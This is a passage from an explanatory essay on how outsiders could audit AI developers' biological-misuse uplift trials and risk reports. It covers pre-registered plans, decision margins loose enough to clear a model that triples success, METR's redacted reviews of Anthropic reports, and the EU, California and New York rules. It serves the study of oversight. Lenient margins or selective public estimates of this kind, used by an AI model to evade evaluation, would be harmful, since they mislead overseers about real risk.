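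The public plan also lets readers check smaller choices. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. They also say they specified their subgroup analyses before unblinding, except those based on how heavily people used the models or YouTube. Readers can check that claim against the plan.

An independent ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment, so an auditor should be able to find in its files when the team asked to lower the threshold for virus production. The date of unblinding is harder to establish. The independent statistician uploaded the assignments to a research database that the team had set up to hide them, and an auditor would want to see who opened them there and when.

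Outsiders are least able to check for trials they have never heard of. AsPredicted lets researchers keep an entry private indefinitely, so finding two public entries doesn't show that only two exist. There is no sign that Active Site hid anything.

This trial is very open by the standards of the field, but no independent party has verified the whole record. The last two checks would fail even with full access, because Active Site ran the trial as research and no company had promised to act on the result.

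### What a perfect record would leave open

An auditor can confirm that participants did the registered task, but not that the task represents the threat. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified the cloning. They warn against concluding that participants could have managed a complete project alone. An auditor can't tell from access logs how much those simplifications matter, so virologists and people who study attackers would have to judge that.

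The records also don't show whether participants got everything they could out of the model. In the wet-lab trial, people in the model arm had four hours of training and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million *tokens* (word fragments). Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Neither the amount of use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. Perhaps the models could not have helped much more with that task, or perhaps nobody in the trial knew how to prompt them effectively.

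The same doubt arises for automated tests. An outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, published in September 2026, noted that Anthropic gave the model a budget of one million tokens, about $50 at list prices, for a biological design task. The critics estimated that the human experts in the comparison received two to ten times more resources. An auditor could confirm the budget but would have to rerun the test with a larger one to learn whether the score would rise.

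An auditor could partly check for unregistered pilots by comparing the registered trials with the developer's records of who had access to the model without safeguards. Piloting a misuse task usually requires giving someone that access, and the developer's systems should record it.

The margin is the most troublesome of the four. Suppose a developer registers the 110-person trial with a margin of 5. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 60% with it, the trial will "rule out" worrying uplift about half the time, even though the model has tripled the success rate. All eight checks would still pass, because the plan is dated, the code runs and the verdict follows from the rule.

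The auditor can at least calculate and publish such figures, including the chance that the trial would clear a model that doubles or triples success. The auditor can also check whether any result could have exceeded the margin. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, no result could have exceeded the upper margin of 5. Readers would then know how easy the test was to pass, but they would still have to judge whether the developer chose the margin because it was safe or convenient.

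### Reviewers who saw non-public evidence

A few outside reviewers have already had private access to a developer's evidence, mostly on risks other than misuse. METR, for example, has examined Anthropic's claims about how much AI is speeding up AI research. The terms of its access are directly relevant to what an uplift auditor could tell the public.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument using non-public materials and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support the claim. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore compare the two, as they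 could compare versions of an amended analysis plan.

The terms of access and publication have varied. For its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and had ten working days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off on the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

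By November METR had much wider access. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR now had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

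The evidence for that judgement is largely hidden. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

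The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed in tone as well as detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

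The public statement was true, but it reported an estimate just under the threshold and left out how uncertain the estimate was. A rule based on confidence bounds prevents this mistake. With such a rule, the public could have learnt that the result was "undetermined" without seeing any confidential figures.

Redaction would do less damage to checks against a registered plan, because most of the auditor's findings would contain no secrets. An uplift auditor could publish "the exclusions match the plan" or "two amendments came after unblinding" without revealing any of the rubric. METR, by contrast, had to weigh many kinds of evidence, so readers who can't see that evidence can't follow its reasoning.

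Biology has had less outside scrutiny of this kind. The critics of the Mythos 5.1 verdict also objected that Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final model to assess other risks but had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological evidence. They suggested letting an assessor see all the non-public data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited, as an example to follow, a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports.

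Another route is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. As of August 2026 it hadn't asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Independent auditors may be hard to find in such a small field. Hong and colleagues thank Nikola Jurkovic, one of the METR reviewers, for helping to design the wet-lab trial, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with its design and operations. Luca Righetti of METR was a senior author. These ties are normal among specialists, but an audit report should list them.

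### What the law requires

Developers have some legal duties to test dangerous models and explain their methods, but the main laws and codes do not require them to fix an analysis plan or decision rule before an uplift trial.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories commit to defining risk levels in terms of model capabilities and to justifying how they decide which risks are acceptable. The code lists uplift studies as a possible evaluation method. It also calls for qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a company can't find a suitable one. A signatory could meet these commitments with a well-run trial even if its analysts chose the primary outcome after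 seeing the data.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties were involved, though the law does not require it to hire any. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

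The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate them. That would have helped an auditor, although a record detailed enough for replication need not include what the developer had planned to do before the test. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

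The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime requiring third-party audits or review before deployment. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators and disclose their results. External evaluation would make a pre-registered plan easier to enforce, but an evaluator can't create that plan after the trial has been run.

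A developer could make pre-registration legally binding on itself under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company's framework promised to register a decision rule before every uplift trial, running a trial without one could break the law. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
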